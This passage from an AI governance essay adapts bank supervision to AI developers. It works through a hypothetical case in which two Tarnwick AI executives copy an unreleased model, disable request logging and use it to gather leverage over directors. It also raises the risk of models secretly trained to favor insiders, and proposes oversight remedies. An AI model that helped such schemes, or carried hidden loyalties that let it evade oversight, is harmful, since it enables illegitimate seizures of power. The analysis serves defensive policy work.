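The people who run the company can also make an unreleased model dangerous. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because AI systems could do work that now requires many people's cooperation. They warned in particular about a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and about systems that are secretly loyal to one person.

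Tarnwick AI is a hypothetical developer with an unreleased model that can plan cyberattacks and political influence campaigns. Employees may use the model only through a system that records every request. The chief executive and the head of infrastructure make a private copy of the model on the company's computers and turn off the recording. For six weeks they use the copy to gather damaging information about directors who oppose them and to plan how to win over government officials. Then an engineer notices unexplained activity and tells the overseer's examiners.

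Most limits on Tarnwick's growth would not affect these two executives, because they do not want to release the model and do not need more customers. A training cap would come too late. A cap on total computing power would hardly affect them, because two people need only a small part of the company's capacity. Shareholders would pay any fine on Tarnwick. These measures might push the board to act, but they would mainly slow employees who had done nothing wrong.

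A confidential finding could make things worse if examiners sent it to management, because the chief executive could destroy evidence. A notice to the independent directors would be more useful, provided they could dismiss both executives. If the chief executive controlled most of the shareholder votes, the directors might be unable to act or afraid to try.

The overseer should therefore begin by temporarily suspending the two executives and the private copy under its chair's emergency power. Within hours, the order would cancel the executives' access, preserve the computer records and put the model under the control of uninvolved employees. Examiners could then look for other copies by comparing the company's total computing use with its recorded requests. The executives could challenge the suspension in court within ten days, but could not regain access in the meantime.

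Permanent removal would need a full hearing. The OCC took about five years to finish its cases against Wells Fargo's former executives, so the temporary suspension would have to last until the hearing ended. Banning a bank executive normally requires proof of harm or personal gain. An AI overseer should be able to ban an executive for a deliberate and serious bypass of controls without that proof, because once executives had used a model to gain power, it might be too late to remove them. The ban should apply at every developer under supervision.

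Even removal would not end the danger if the executives had taken a copy of the model out of the company. The overseer would then need help from the police and from companies that rent out computers. The executives might also have trained the model to secretly favor them. Examiners would have to test for that before lifting the suspension, or Tarnwick would have to return to a version from before the executives had access.

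Controls on internal use could make such a scheme harder to start. The overseer could require two people to approve any copy of a powerful model and have the records sent to examiners automatically, so that no executive could stop them from being sent. Mehta would send reports of insider threats to groups of government and outside experts that are independent of the developer. Protecting employees who report misconduct would matter just as much, because the first warning in this case came from an engineer.

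### Objections to the bank model

The Wells Fargo cap lasted more than seven years, while AI models can change greatly within months. Mehta acknowledges that this speed leaves supervisors less time for judgment, and that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend money after things go wrong. But the cap lasted that long because Wells Fargo was slow to repair itself, not because the Fed was slow to restrain it once it had decided to act. A ban on releases and limits on internal use could take effect on the first day and stay in force until the repairs were done.

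Rapid AI development creates another difficulty, because a repair that works for one model may fail for a more capable successor. The overseer would have to approve controls for a stated level of capability and test them again when a model exceeded it. If the developer's models improved faster than examiners could test them, the restrictions would have to stay in place, and pressure to lift them would grow.

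A capped AI developer might also lose customers to a company with worse controls. When Wells Fargo turned away corporate deposits, many went to regional banks. The best response is to hold every large developer to the same standard and examine the same issue at all of them at once, so that a careless competitor faces sanctions too. Without such a standard, competition may already be weakening safety. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

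This reply is much weaker when the competitors are foreign. An overseer can stop a foreign company from selling a model in its country, but it cannot easily limit what the company does at home. Mehta thinks common minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would help. Until then, an overseer may have to choose between a domestic developer with poor controls and a foreign rival it cannot inspect. It could make that choice less harmful by restricting only the activities that the failed control affects.

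Secrecy would make it hard for the public to judge any of these decisions. According to a speech published by BIS, an organization of central banks, bank supervision is much harder to observe than other kinds of regulation. Confidential findings can hide years of inaction, as they did at Wells Fargo. Officials may grow too sympathetic to the companies they examine or hope to work for them later. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised.

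The overseer should also have to disclose problems that last too long. It could publish the number and age of open findings at each developer every quarter, and describe any finding still uncorrected after 90 days. It might have to leave out details that would help an attacker. An independent inspector with full access could check whether officials were using that exception to protect themselves.

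The danger of abuse is harder to address, because an effective overseer needs great power over companies that may become central to the economy and national security. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use control over releases to punish critics, favor an ally's company or demand political changes to a model's answers. The group often criticizes President Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that the administration refused to publish its framework for approving models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* similarly describes the criteria for blocking releases as unspecified. Some critics quoted in Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* fear that any system of advance approval would "concentrate power in the hands of regulators".

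These are good reasons to limit an overseer's powers, but the lack of a law did not stop the US government from restricting models in 2026. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court, and could forbid demands about a model's political views. Congress could keep the right to overturn a restriction, as the Center for American Progress suggests. Mehta would also limit how the government may use the information it collects and make the overseer's powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

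Examiners should test sensitive models on the developer's premises so that the government does not acquire its own copies. Otherwise, inspections could give officials the same private access that the overseer is supposed to deny to executives. Courts and legislators would still have to enforce these limits, and a government willing to ignore both could abuse the overseer despite the statute.
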